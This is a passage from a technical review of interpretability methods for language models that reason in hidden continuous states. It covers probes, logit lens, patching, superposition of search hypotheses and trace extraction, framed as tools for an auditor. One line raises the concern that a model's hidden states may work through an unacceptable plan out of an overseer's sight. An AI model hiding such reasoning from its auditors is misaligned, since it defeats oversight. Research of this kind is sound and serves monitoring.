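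With three updates, the results looked more like step-by-step reasoning. s₂ became decodable in the early thoughts, and s₃ near the marker that closes the latent mode. Patching gave broadly similar results. Restoring early thoughts repaired errors in x₁ and x₂, while an error in x₃ was easiest to repair at the closing marker. This pattern appeared in most training runs, but in some only s₃ was decodable.

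With four or more updates, only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, was reliably decodable. On problems with seven updates, for example, s₆ appeared in the early thoughts and s₇ in the later ones, but s₂ to s₅ were not decodable. The same pattern held with 31 updates, and training models with one to 20 thoughts did not reliably produce a longer sequence of decodable values.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the past the task allows a model to forget. Suppose one input is 25. Multiplying by 25 and dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 0 if the previous value was even and 25 if it was odd, so nothing else about the earlier values matters any more. In general, if the input and the modulus have the greatest common divisor d, the update merges d different values into one. With the modulus 50, only 20 of the 49 possible inputs merge nothing. If u is the share of such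 inputs, the expected number of updates after the last merging one is, in a long problem,

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx \frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{20/49}{29/49} \approx 0.7$$

so a model can often get by with a rough summary of the past and the last update or two. With a prime modulus such as 41, no update merges anything. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value stopped being decodable. The researchers found the same contrast in a second task, in which the model applies a sequence of arbitrary functions and they controlled how many of the functions merge values.

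A missing step in the decoded trace may therefore be a step the model did not need, but the readings alone don't prove that. When the researchers corrupted an early input, restoring certain thoughts recovered some accuracy, and generally more when the corrupted input came later. The thoughts evidently contain something about the earlier inputs, either a compressed summary or perhaps intermediate values in a form that the logit lens and the probes miss. The models in these experiments are tiny and trained on synthetic problems, so the finding is better evidence that thoughts can fail to match steps than of how often this happens in larger models.

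### The scratchpad pattern in CODI

A change in decoded content would be a convenient boundary between steps, and CODI reportedly shows a regular pattern of such changes. On arithmetic problems, the logit lens finds intermediate results at every second position and almost none in between. Several researchers have taken this as a sign that the model uses its thoughts as a scratchpad. *Scratchpad Thinking* (Peters, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes even positions as storing a result and odd positions as computing the next one, which would make each step two thoughts long.

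Aswal and colleagues reproduced the pattern and then looked for it in their other models. They decoded seven states per problem, numbered 0 to 6, and recorded the share of problems in which the decoded tokens included an intermediate result from the written solution.

| Match with an intermediate result (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, GPT-2 | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 | 70.1 |
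| Coconut, GPT-2 | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Written steps only, GPT-2 | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 |
| Placeholder control, GPT-2 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 71.8 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 44.3 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 53.3 |

Coconut also alternates, but with its peaks at the odd positions. The GPT-2 trained only on written steps never learned to reason in latent states, but it alternates in the same places as CODI, though less sharply. One plausible source of this pattern is the written solutions, in which numbers alternate with operators and separators. At CODI's odd positions, the logit lens mostly shows formatting tokens, which is weak evidence that these positions compute anything.

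The placeholder control does not alternate, and its overall match rate is higher than CODI's. Neither a high match rate nor alternation is specific to CODI's training method. On Llama, even CODI loses the two-step rhythm, and its peaks are three positions apart. Its overall match rate there is 30.2%, while a Llama with no training on the task reaches 30.7% at positions the researchers inserted.

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the results appear in order by counting how often the first position matches the first written step, the second position the second step, and so on. In CODI on GPT-2, this step alignment starts at 63.9% and falls to 15.3%, 3.2% and 0.2% at the later even positions. It also declines in the other trained models, and the researchers take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad.

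This argument is less convincing than the comparison with controls. If CODI used two positions per step, its second result would appear at the third position, and the test would score it as a miss. Some of the decay is also unavoidable, because the rates appear to cover all 1,319 test problems, most of which have fewer than seven steps. The test results are evidence against a scratchpad with one thought per step, but an ordered scratchpad with two thoughts per step could also fail the test.

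The paper's gradient measurements give some reason to think that CODI's positions differ in role. On GPT-2, the gradient subspace, which contains the directions the model's loss is most sensitive to, has 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13 directions at positions 0 to 5. These counts alternate as the decoded results do, and Coconut shows nothing similar. On Llama, the counts are 185, 159, 150, 214, 167 and 131, with peaks at positions 0 and 3, as in the table. The pattern in CODI is therefore probably more than an artefact of the logit lens. But a larger number of sensitive directions doesn't show that a position stores a result, and the pattern differs between GPT-2 and Llama, so an auditor would have to measure it again for each model.

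Changes in decoded content can also fail to show where steps begin and end. For Coconut on GPT-2, the top decoded token at every position on ProsQA logic puzzles was the marker that introduces the answer. Dividing the computation wherever the top token changed would therefore give a single step, although the puzzles take three to six. A single state can also contain more than one result. At about 22% of CODI's even positions on GPT-2, the decoded tokens included at least two different intermediate results.

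### Influence that skips thoughts

Even if the thoughts don't correspond to written steps, they might still form a chain in which each one acts mainly through the next. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests this on GSM8k with Coconut and CODI models of 0.1 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers replaced thought t with zeros, stopped the reasoning after a later thought s, and measured how far the probabilities for the correct answer's tokens had shifted:

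$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\text{KL}\Big(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid a_{<\ell})\,\Big\|\,p^{(s)}_{\text{do}(t)}(\cdot\mid a_{<\ell})\Big)\right]$$

Here a₁ to a_L are the tokens of the correct answer, and "do(t)" marks the run with thought t set to zero. For comparison, the researchers did the same with models that write out their reasoning. They divided the text into up to six segments and represented each segment by the state at its last token.

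Locality here is the share of all influence that runs between neighbouring steps. Six steps form 15 ordered pairs, five of them neighbours, so evenly spread influence would give a locality of 0.33. Written reasoning scored at least 0.6 in every model. The latent models scored markedly lower, and more of their influence reached the late steps. Coconut often had strong links from early thoughts straight to the last one, while CODI relied less on these and varied more between models.

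This is a good reason not to read thoughts as a chain, but the links are easy to overinterpret. W measures how much the answer changes when the model has to answer after thought s, not how much thought s itself changes. The answer tokens can attend to every earlier thought, so a strong link from the first thought to the sixth might mean only that the answer draws directly on the first.

The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a thought has only one position and zeroing its state removes the whole thought, while zeroing the last token of a written segment leaves the rest intact. Zeros are an unusual input for these models, but the researchers tried five other replacements on CODI's Llama version and found similar differences between thoughts in how often the answer changed.

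### Predicting one thought from the last

Aswal and colleagues looked for a chain in the thoughts themselves. They tested whether a simple function can predict each thought from the n thoughts before it:

$$h_t \approx f(h_{t-1}, \dots, h_{t-n}), \qquad n = 1, \dots, 5$$

The number n is the Markov order. If adding older thoughts did not improve on the predictions made with n = 1, the latest thought would contain all the information needed to predict the next one. The researchers fitted f both as a linear map and as a small two-layer network. They scored the predictions on new problems by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. They also tried a baseline that predicts that the next thought will equal the last.

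For GPT-2 on ProsQA, copying the last thought was a hard baseline to beat in Coconut, CODI and the placeholder control. Their thoughts barely change after the first, so dividing them into steps makes little sense. This fits the earlier finding that these models don't need their thoughts for logic puzzles. On arithmetic, copying the last thought predicted poorly for Coconut and CODI. The small network predicted best and the linear map did almost as well, so their thoughts change from one position to the next in a fairly regular way.

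On Llama, the division between tasks is less clear. Coconut's thoughts barely changed on arithmetic, yet deleting them lowered its accuracy by 21 points. CODI's thoughts changed on ProsQA, but deleting them there did not lower its accuracy. How much the thoughts change is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's accuracy depends on them.

The method has two weaknesses as a test for step boundaries. First, the main results average over all five values of n, which hides whether the latest thought alone would have been enough. Second, R² mostly measures how well a function predicts the bulk of the vector, so it could be high even if the function fails to predict the small part that distinguishes 30 from 40. Aswal and colleagues partly address the second weakness by repeating the test inside the gradient subspace. There, even thoughts that had looked static on ProsQA changed from position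 to position, and the small network predicted them well.

### The ends of Ouro's loops

In recurrent-depth models, the end of each loop is a more promising boundary. Wang and Reid measured how readable the state is at that point in Ouro, which is trained with a loss at the end of every loop. With the logit lens, the top word at the end of the third loop matched the model's final prediction for 92% of tokens. One layer before the end of the fourth loop, it matched for only 71%, even though that state is 47 layers closer to the output.

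They used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is..." to follow a single idea through the loops. To answer, the model has to identify Italy, which the prompt does not name. In the middle layers of the first loop, the Jacobian lens showed only words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the middle layers of the second loop, it showed "Italy", which stayed readable in the third and fourth loops.

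Wang and Reid tested whether the second loop passes "Italy" on to the third in the same form. They took the state from the middle of the second loop and used the average Jacobian to carry it forward to the middle of the third. The result no longer contained a recognisable "Italy". The part of the vector pointing towards the word was about a tenth as strong as in the real third-loop state, and no stronger than for a control word, whereas the vector as a whole kept 27% to 46% of its size.

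Distance alone doesn't explain the loss. In Qwen3.6-27B, a conventional model with 64 separate layers, the same kind of map preserved "Italy" across 39 layers, even though it reproduced the overall state less well than the map across Ouro's boundary. "Italy" also survived within a single Ouro loop.

Wang and Reid conclude that each loop decodes its result into something close to output words and the next loop re-encodes it in its own internal form. They say the content is "destroyed" at the boundary and derived again, but that word may be too strong, since the test shows only that an average linear map can't track the content across it. Their ablation experiments suggest that some of the content gets through. Removing the direction for one relevant concept from the second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, presumably because the later loops could rebuild it. Removing the ten concept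 directions that best described each state left only 6 of the 42 correct. Removing ten directions for random words did far less damage, so the later loops evidently depend on what the second loop worked out.

Two individual prompts are enough to show that a loop can also hold more or less than one written step of reasoning. When Ouro was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, its top word at the end of the first loop was "Paris", so it had merged two steps, finding the country and finding its capital. On 47+38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the answer settled in the middle layers only in the fourth, so the model spread one addition over several loops.

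### Testing a boundary by factorisation

A loop end could still be a useful boundary if it separates the computation into parts that one can analyse independently. In one sense, every layer does this, because the states at all positions after that layer determine what the rest of the network will do (in Huginn, together with the input that the model adds again on every pass). A more useful test is whether one can work out the average effect of one part on the next without knowing the prompt.

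Wang and Reid test this with three points in the network, an early layer v, a proposed boundary w and a later layer t. For any one prompt, the effect of v on t is exactly the effect of v on w followed by the effect of w on t. In terms of Jacobians, the long journey is the product of its two legs. The same need not hold for averages over many prompts. The factorisation test therefore compares the average Jacobian of the whole journey with the product of the average Jacobians of the legs:

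$$\cos\big(J_{v\to t},\; J_{w\to t}\,J_{v\to w}\big)$$

A value near 1 means that the two agree in everything but size.

Suppose a state has only two numbers. The first number passes through both legs unchanged. For half of the prompts, the first leg flips the sign of the second number and the second leg flips it back. Both numbers therefore always arrive intact. But the average of each leg preserves only the first number, because the positive and negative effects on the second cancel out. The cosine is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. Because the legs depend on each other, analysing them separately would miss half of what gets through.

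| Model | Proposed boundary | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 2.6B | Ends of the second and third loops | 0.94–1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Layer 24 of 64 | 0.69–0.95 |
| Huginn, 3.5B | Ends of the 8th and 12th of 16 recurrences | 0.25–0.84 |

In Ouro, the two legs are almost independent on average, and one can analyse each loop separately and then combine the results. In Qwen3.6, this approach works fairly well when the starting layer is close to the boundary, but less well when it is further away. In Huginn, it often fails badly.

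Huginn's values are low even though its recurrences are very regular. Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses to the 8th and 12th recurrences and compared them at layers the same distance from their targets. The lenses had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so the core has practically the same average effect each time. But the repetitions aren't self-contained steps, because Huginn passes its raw state to the next recurrence without first turning it into a prediction, and prompt-specific information carries over. An answer found by the second or third recurrence stays readable through all 16 because the re-added input sustains it, so the content doesn't show where later steps begin.

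The test measures only average linear effects, and a high cosine doesn't show whether specific content such as "Italy" is transmitted. The main comparison also cuts Ouro only at the ends of loops, never in the middle, so it is hard to tell how much of Ouro's high value comes from the loop boundary and how much from the model in general.

Of the four latent-reasoning designs, only Ouro has step boundaries supported by strong evidence. At the end of each loop, the output layer can read the state, the internal form of the content changes, and the computation separates cleanly on average. This is probably because training scores a prediction there, but Wang and Reid tested only one model of each design, and Ouro and Huginn differ in many other ways, including the input that Huginn adds on every pass. Huginn's recurrences are a convenient unit for counting, but they do not divide the reasoning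 into steps. In Coconut and CODI, the positions are separate, but a step can span several positions or take place outside them, and the pattern depends on the task and the underlying model. An auditor of these models would have to find the steps by intervention for each kind of problem. Liang and Pan could do this because they already knew every intermediate value.

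## Separating several hypotheses held in one state

Even if an auditor has found the right step boundaries, one step may hold several hypotheses. Suppose a model is looking for a route through a graph and comes to a fork. If it writes out its reasoning, it has to name one branch, but a hidden state could hold both (search-frontier superposition). A decoder that returns only the most likely word would miss the other branch. An auditor may care about that branch too, because a model might work through an unacceptable plan before it settles on an acceptable one.

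Feature superposition can look similar to a state holding several hypotheses. It occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so its token directions overlap even when a state holds only one token. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, call feature superposition and the superposition of hypotheses "mathematically distinct despite the shared name". Overlapping directions still make it harder to tell which hypotheses a state holds.

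The other phenomenon is ordinary uncertainty about the next word. A model may assign 60% probability to "left" and 40% to "right" even if it will pick one and do nothing further with the other. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) defines superposition as a state that encodes "a distribution over multiple candidate continuations", and ordinary uncertainty meets that definition. A search also requires later computation to extend each candidate.

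### Searching a graph with a sum of nodes

Based on case studies with the ProsQA logic puzzles, Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut's thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, which explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out such a search with continuous thoughts.

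In their task, the prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, a starting node and two possible destinations, exactly one of which the start can reach. Let V_c be the set of nodes within c steps of the start, and u_v the embedding of node v. In the construction, thought number c is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} u_v$$

so every node reached so far has the same weight. The first layer copies the source and target of each edge to the marker that ends the edge in the prompt. In the second layer, the thought attends to the edges whose source it already contains, because its inner product with those sources is positive and its inner product with all others is zero. Attention adds the targets of these edges to the thought. A small network then deletes faint entries and makes the remaining weights equal, which gives the next thought.

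Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. The model's successive thoughts are A, (A+B+C)/√3, and (A+B+C+D+E)/√5, so it reaches both D and E in two steps. A model that writes one node at a time has to choose between B and C and may have to backtrack. At the end, the model picks whichever destination has the higher score in the sum.

In general, the model needs about as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. In the best known result for transformers of fixed depth that write out their steps, they need on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether fewer written steps could be enough.

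The proof assumes that all token embeddings are exactly orthogonal, which requires at least one dimension per token. This is possible with a small artificial vocabulary but not with GPT-2's.

### How many hypotheses a decoder could recover

An idealised calculation gives a sense of how much this overlap matters. Give every token a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions, add up m of them, and rescale the sum to length 1. Random directions are nearly at right angles, so the sum has a length of about √m before rescaling, and each member's inner product with the result is about 1/√m. Tokens outside the sum also score slightly above or below zero by chance. For a vocabulary of N tokens,

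$$\text{member} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \text{largest chance score} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

With d = 768 and N = 50,000, the largest chance score is about 0.17. Members' scores fall to that level when m reaches d/(2 ln N), or about 35, and reading becomes unreliable beyond that. The limit for recovering every member without a false reading is around 15 to 20, because the members' own scores also vary by chance. An auditor who already knows the possible hypotheses can read more of them at once. With only 28 candidates, the largest chance score is about 0.09, and the limit of 35 rises above 100.

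Unequal weights make the weaker hypotheses much harder to find. If hypothesis i has weight w_i, its score is about

$$\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

Even when a state holds only two hypotheses, the weaker one's score can fall below the chance level. For example, weights of 10 and 1 give scores of about 0.995 and 0.10.

Correlated embeddings create false readings. Suppose a state is the sum of ten word embeddings, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Each word then has a cosine similarity of about 0.61 with the state, but an eleventh word that is equally similar to all ten scores 0.49 without being in the sum. With random directions, the scores would be 0.32 and about zero. This is a realistic concern for arithmetic, where the hypotheses may be similar numbers.

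Real embeddings also fill less of the space than random ones. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* that the embedding matrices of several language models have an effective rank well below their nominal dimension. If only 200 of 768 dimensions were useful, the limit of 35 would fall to about nine. A decoder that estimates all the weights jointly, instead of scoring each word separately, could correct for some of the correlations. All these estimates assume that the model stores hypotheses as a sum of word directions, but it may store them in some other form.

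### Signs of a search frontier in models trained from scratch

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory on a two-layer model. They trained it from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four steps, using a separate token for each node. With continuous thoughts, the model solved nearly all of the problems. Models that wrote out their steps or answered immediately solved about 75% (guessing would give 50%), and a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps solved 83%.

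The internal measurements partly agree with the construction. While producing the first thought, the second layer gave edges from reachable nodes an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. The thoughts were also more similar to the embeddings of nodes already reached than to those of other nodes. But the weights were not equal. By the fourth step, edges on the correct route scored 2.23, while frontier edges (those leaving the most recently reached nodes) averaged 0.61. If the thoughts themselves are this uneven, a decoder could easily miss the alternatives late in the search.

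It isn't obvious why training would produce a frontier at all, since each training problem shows only one correct route. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analysed a simplified version of the model mathematically. If node u has weight λ_u in the current thought, the weight of node v in the next one is

$$\beta_v = \lambda_v\,\mathbb{1}[v\in V_c] \;+\; \mu\sum_{u\in V_c,\;u\to v}\lambda_u$$

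The first term carries over nodes already reached. The second adds the nodes one edge further on, and μ measures how strongly the model follows edges. If the reached nodes have equal weights, a new node with edges from two of them gets twice the weight of a new node with an edge from only one. If μ grew without limit, the best-connected node would crowd out the others. The analysis shows that μ rises and then levels off if the correct next node is not the best-connected one, so several branches keep comparable weights. In an experiment with a two-layer model, a proxy for μ leveled off after about 125 passes through the data.

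The training signal seems to matter too. Gu and Fu argue that supervising only the final step can't produce the ideal equal-weight state, because the signal to the earlier layers fades too quickly. On three-step problems, the final state's cosine similarity to the ideal was 0.37 when only the last step was supervised and 0.69 when every step was. Coconut's curriculum gives some supervision at intermediate steps, while CODI matches the teacher's hidden state only just before the answer. If the result carries over, CODI is less likely than Coconut to hold a search frontier.

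In a partly independent test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, using the same approach and a 40-token vocabulary, with pretrained models fine-tuned on the original ProsQA.

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts (%) | Without thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, 124M | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Fine-tuned SmolLM2, 135M | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Fine-tuned SmolLM2, 360M | 98.7 | 98.0 |
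| Fine-tuned SmolLM2, 1.7B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| From scratch, 8 layers | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 71.7 | 54.4 |

The from-scratch figures are averages over three training runs, but the paper's headline comparison for the two-layer model, 94.5% with thoughts and 13.8% without, comes from a single run. Guessing between the two destinations would give 50%. Both the 13.8% and the 30.9% average are below that, so the model without thoughts probably often named neither destination. The drop is therefore partly a failure to answer in the right form, and it overstates how much reasoning the thoughts contribute.

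The paper is also inconsistent about whether adding layers leads the model to bypass its thoughts. The main text concludes that it does not, but the averages suggest that it does, and the appendix says that deeper models can extract the answer without the thoughts.

Width had a clearer effect. Two-layer models with 128 dimensions gained only 6.5 percentage points from their thoughts, but those with 256 gained 48.2. The narrower models may have lacked space. The construction by Zhu and colleagues reserves room for three copies of every token embedding, which for 40 tokens takes 120 dimensions and would leave only 8 of the 128 for encoding positions. However, a trained model could pack the same information more tightly, and four-layer models needed 384 dimensions to gain much.

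When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the output layer to the thoughts of the two-layer model, the correct next node usually had the highest probability, but neighbouring nodes on wrong routes also had substantial probability. They interpret this as superposition, but the training objective also rewards this distribution. At each stage, the model learns to predict the next node on the correct route, and the vector it uses for this prediction is also the thought it feeds back. A model that can't yet identify the correct branch should therefore spread its probability over the branches, whether or not it goes on to explore them all.

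The best evidence that the two-layer model explores several branches at once is its accuracy. If it committed to one branch at each fork, it should do about as well as a model that writes out its steps, but it does much better. This evidence is indirect and comes from models of about 15 million parameters on small artificial graphs.

### Why pretrained models tend to commit to one candidate

In the fine-tuned models, thoughts made a difference of at most one point, consistent with the early-stopping results on the same puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the nodes through GPT-2's thoughts. In a model with written steps, the correct next node dominated early on, and the final answer dominated only at the last step. In Coconut, the final answer dominated from the start, so the model had apparently found it while processing the prompt and then copied it from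 thought to thought. On the 17 of 500 test problems that Coconut solved only with its thoughts, the final answer received just 25% to 35% of the probability, so the thoughts may help produce the answer in these rare cases.

Aswal and colleagues give another reason to doubt that fine-tuned Coconut models perform a breadth-first search. When they tested their models for a search frontier, the placeholder control also passed, even though it feeds no hidden states back. The frontier pattern is therefore not evidence that continuous thoughts carry out a search.

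Researchers can also force a mixture on a model that has had no latent training. Soft Thinking feeds back a sum of word embeddings, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied it to models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, much larger than most in this field. In the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, replacing a mixture with its most likely word hardly changed the hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the two versions.

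That comparison is weaker than it looks because the mixtures were, on average, already close to a single word. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, which for two words corresponds to a split of about 96% to 4%. When the probability was spread more evenly, it was mostly between prepositions or punctuation marks. The researchers therefore also tried equal weights for 3, 10 or 15 words. In the middle layers, these mixtures also ended up close to what the single most likely word would have produced.

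Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, measured the loss more directly. In one test, the question "What color is [_]?" contained a vector made of 50% "blood", 25% "grass" and 25% "sky". A model that preserved the mixture would answer red half the time, but the probability of "red" was 99.5%. For mixtures of two words, Backour located the resulting hidden state h(w) on the line between the two unmixed states, h(0) and h(1). If Δ = h(1) − h(0) is the gap between them, the position on that line is

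$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\Delta\cdot\big(h(w)-h(0)\big)}{\Delta\cdot\Delta}$$

If the network preserves a mixture with weight w on the first word, α(w) equals w. Backour turned the average error over 1,000 questions into a score that is 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for a network that switches abruptly from one word to the other at w = 0.5.

| Model | Trained | Same architecture, untrained |
|---|---|---|
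| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Untrained networks distort mixtures somewhat, and training makes the distortion considerably worse. Within each model family, larger models also preserved mixtures less well. So a search frontier in a two-layer model is weak evidence that a large pretrained model would keep one. Some of the loss may be harmless or even useful, though, since treating each input as one word suits a model that reads ordinary text.

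The feedback loop can destroy a mixture even if the network itself preserves it perfectly. Let u be the difference between the weights of two candidates, so that 0 means an even split and 1 means that only the first remains. After one step of feedback through the softmax,

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b_t + L_t u_t}{2}\right)$$

Here L measures how differently the two candidates would influence what comes next, and b is any preference they share. With b = 0 and L = 4, a starting split of 55% to 45% becomes about 97% to 3% after five steps. With L = 1, the difference at least halves at every step, so the split soon becomes too even to show which candidate was ahead. Neither case preserves the original weights, and the behaviour changes at L = 2. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, L was mostly above 2, so the leading candidate tended to dominate.

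Coconut feeds back its hidden state without passing it through the softmax, so it avoids this problem. Backour did not test a model trained for latent reasoning. Pretraining on text is also not enough to explain every collapse. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a small model on written solutions and then with Coconut, and it still spread its probability over several branches.

### Counting reasoning chains in Latent-SFT

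Deng and colleagues make the strongest claim of superposition in pretrained models. Their method, Latent-SFT, restricts each thought to a weighted sum of word embeddings. An encoder first compresses every two or four tokens of a written solution into one such sum, and the language model then learns to produce these sums. On GSM8k-Aug, a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 52.4% with about 13 latent steps, compared with 49.4% for a version that wrote about 70 tokens.

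To find out whether the thoughts follow several solutions at once, the researchers had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to the test problems. They matched each solution's tokens to the latent steps and added up the probability that each step gave to the matching tokens. The average logarithm of these sums over all steps is the solution's score. A softmax turns the scores of the M solutions into shares P_m, and the effective number of solutions is

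$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_{m=1}^{M} P_m \ln P_m\Big)$$

This number is 1 if one solution has the entire share and M if all M solutions have equal shares. The models averaged roughly 3 to 4, and Deng and colleagues count anything above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning.

The measure can indicate several solutions when the model follows only one, because alternative solutions to the same problem share many numbers and symbols. Suppose two solutions match at nine of ten latent steps. At the tenth, the model gives the first solution's tokens a probability of 0.9 and the second's 0.01. Averaging over all ten steps reduces this ninetyfold difference to shares of about 61% and 39%. N_eff is then 1.95, well above the threshold, even though the model gives the second solution very little probability at the only step where the two differ. The ratio of the two shares is 0.64, and the researchers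 treat an average ratio above 0.6 as a sign of strong competition between solutions.

A mixture may also contain several words because it compresses consecutive tokens of one solution, as Latent-SFT trains it to do. Deng and colleagues confirm in their own analysis that the thoughts do this. Separating compression from parallel reasoning would require at least the N_eff of a control model, such as one that writes out a single solution, which they do not report. The benchmark results are good evidence that these compressed thoughts are useful, but the overall evidence that they hold three or four lines of reasoning is weak.

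### What a decoder would have to return

To decode a state that holds several hypotheses, the decoder first has to find the right set of them. A list of likely words is not enough to describe such a state. Gu and Fu give three criteria for a state that represents all the nodes reached so far: it must not be concentrated on a single node, every reached node must contribute to it, and unreached nodes must score close to zero. The same criteria can be used to check a decoded set.

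The decoder also has to estimate the weight of each hypothesis. A plan with 2% of the weight may matter much less than one with 40%, and without accurate estimates a researcher can't remove one hypothesis without altering the others. Suppose a state is the sum of two hypotheses, B and C, whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Deleting everything in the direction of C also lowers the score of B by 30%. To leave B intact, the researcher has to subtract only what C contributed, which requires knowing C's weight.

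Finally, the decoder has to establish which values belong together. If one hypothesis is "3 boxes of 10" and another is "4 boxes of 20", a simple sum contains 3, 4, 10 and 20. "3 boxes of 20" and "4 boxes of 10" would give the same sum, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart from that vector. The graph construction has the same limitation. Its thoughts record that the search has reached D and E, but not whether it reached D through B or C. An auditor can often work this out from the edges in the prompt, but a word problem may not provide anything similar. To keep such pairs apart, a model would have to encode the pairing somehow, perhaps with separate directions for "3 with 10" and "3 with 20", and decoders based on single words would not show that pairing.

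### Removing one hypothesis

Whether a state holds several working hypotheses is a causal question, and the most direct test is to remove one and see whether the others continue as predicted. In the earlier example, the second thought contains A, B and C. Subtracting C should remove E, which comes from C, from the next thought and leave D, which comes from B. Subtracting B should do the reverse. If only the leading candidate influenced the later computation, removing the weaker one would make no difference.

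In the construction, A is still in the thought after C has gone. Because A leads to C, the next thought will contain C again, and E will reappear one step late. An auditor who expected E to vanish for good would wrongly conclude that the test had failed. If the model is allowed only two steps, it should fail on questions about E but still succeed on questions about D.

The test also needs controls. Subtracting a random vector of the same size should leave both branches intact, as should subtracting a node that the search has not reached. A stronger test would replace C with another node in the graph and check whether that node's successors appear in the next thought.

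None of the experiments above did this. Zhu and colleagues relied on attention scores and similarities, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed all the thoughts together, and Deng and colleagues measured probabilities without intervening. Wang and Reid did remove single concepts from Ouro, but these were parts of one line of reasoning, not competing hypotheses. The two-layer graph model would be the easiest place to start, because the graph determines which nodes should appear after every edit. A pretrained model would be harder to test, because researchers would first have to find a task on which it keeps several hypotheses long enough for one to be removed.

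## Extracting a reasoning trace and testing it by intervention

If a model follows a single line of reasoning, an auditor can try to join the values decoded from its separate hidden states into a trace, such as one product, then another, then their sum. A plausible trace can arise by chance, so the auditor also has to change the prompt or a hidden state and check whether the decoded values and the answer change as the trace predicts.

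Researchers have done this mainly with Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama, on arithmetic problems.

### Searching for a known trace

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's first algorithm, backtracking, looks for a gold trace that the researcher already has. It applies the logit lens to seven latent states, one at the opening marker and one at each of the six thoughts, and keeps the ten most likely tokens at each. It then works backwards from the final answer, which must be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. The numbers that produce the answer must appear at earlier positions, and the numbers that produce those must appear earlier still. The search ignores operators such as + and × because the logit lens rarely finds them.

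In one example, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace is 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. In Coconut on GPT-2, the search found 3 and 10 at position 0, 30 at position 1, 5 and 8 at position 3, 40 at position 4, and 70 at position 6.

For that model, the search found the original gold trace in 54% of correct answers. The rate rose to 65% when any of several valid solutions counted, and to 93% when numbers from the question also counted as operands. For Coconut on Llama and both CODI models, the rate was 65% to 71% with the question numbers but only 8% to 17% without them, because these models mostly encode results and not operands. Across all four models, the search found a gold trace in 24% to 36% of wrong answers, and at least one of five random traces in 2% to 8% of problems.

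Counting the question numbers is reasonable, since a model can read them from the prompt through attention, but it makes the search much easier. In Carmen's problem, only the intermediate results 30 and 40 still have to be found. The random traces are also a weak comparison, because they come from other problems and few of their numbers occur in the question. A harder comparison would use wrong solutions built from the same numbers, such as 10×8=80, 5×3=15 and 80+15=95.

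The search finds a gold trace more often for right answers than for wrong ones, partly because of how the method works. The search fails at once unless the correct answer is in the top ten, which is true by definition when the model answers correctly but only 46.5% to 56.0% of the time when it answers wrongly. Among the wrong answers that pass this step, the search finds a gold trace about twice as often as it does among all wrong answers.

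Finding a gold trace behind a wrong answer also doesn't mean the model followed it. In another example, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. The gold trace is 5×8=40 and 100−40=60. Coconut answered 140, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still found the gold trace, because 40 appears in both solutions and 60 was the sixth most likely token at the answer position.

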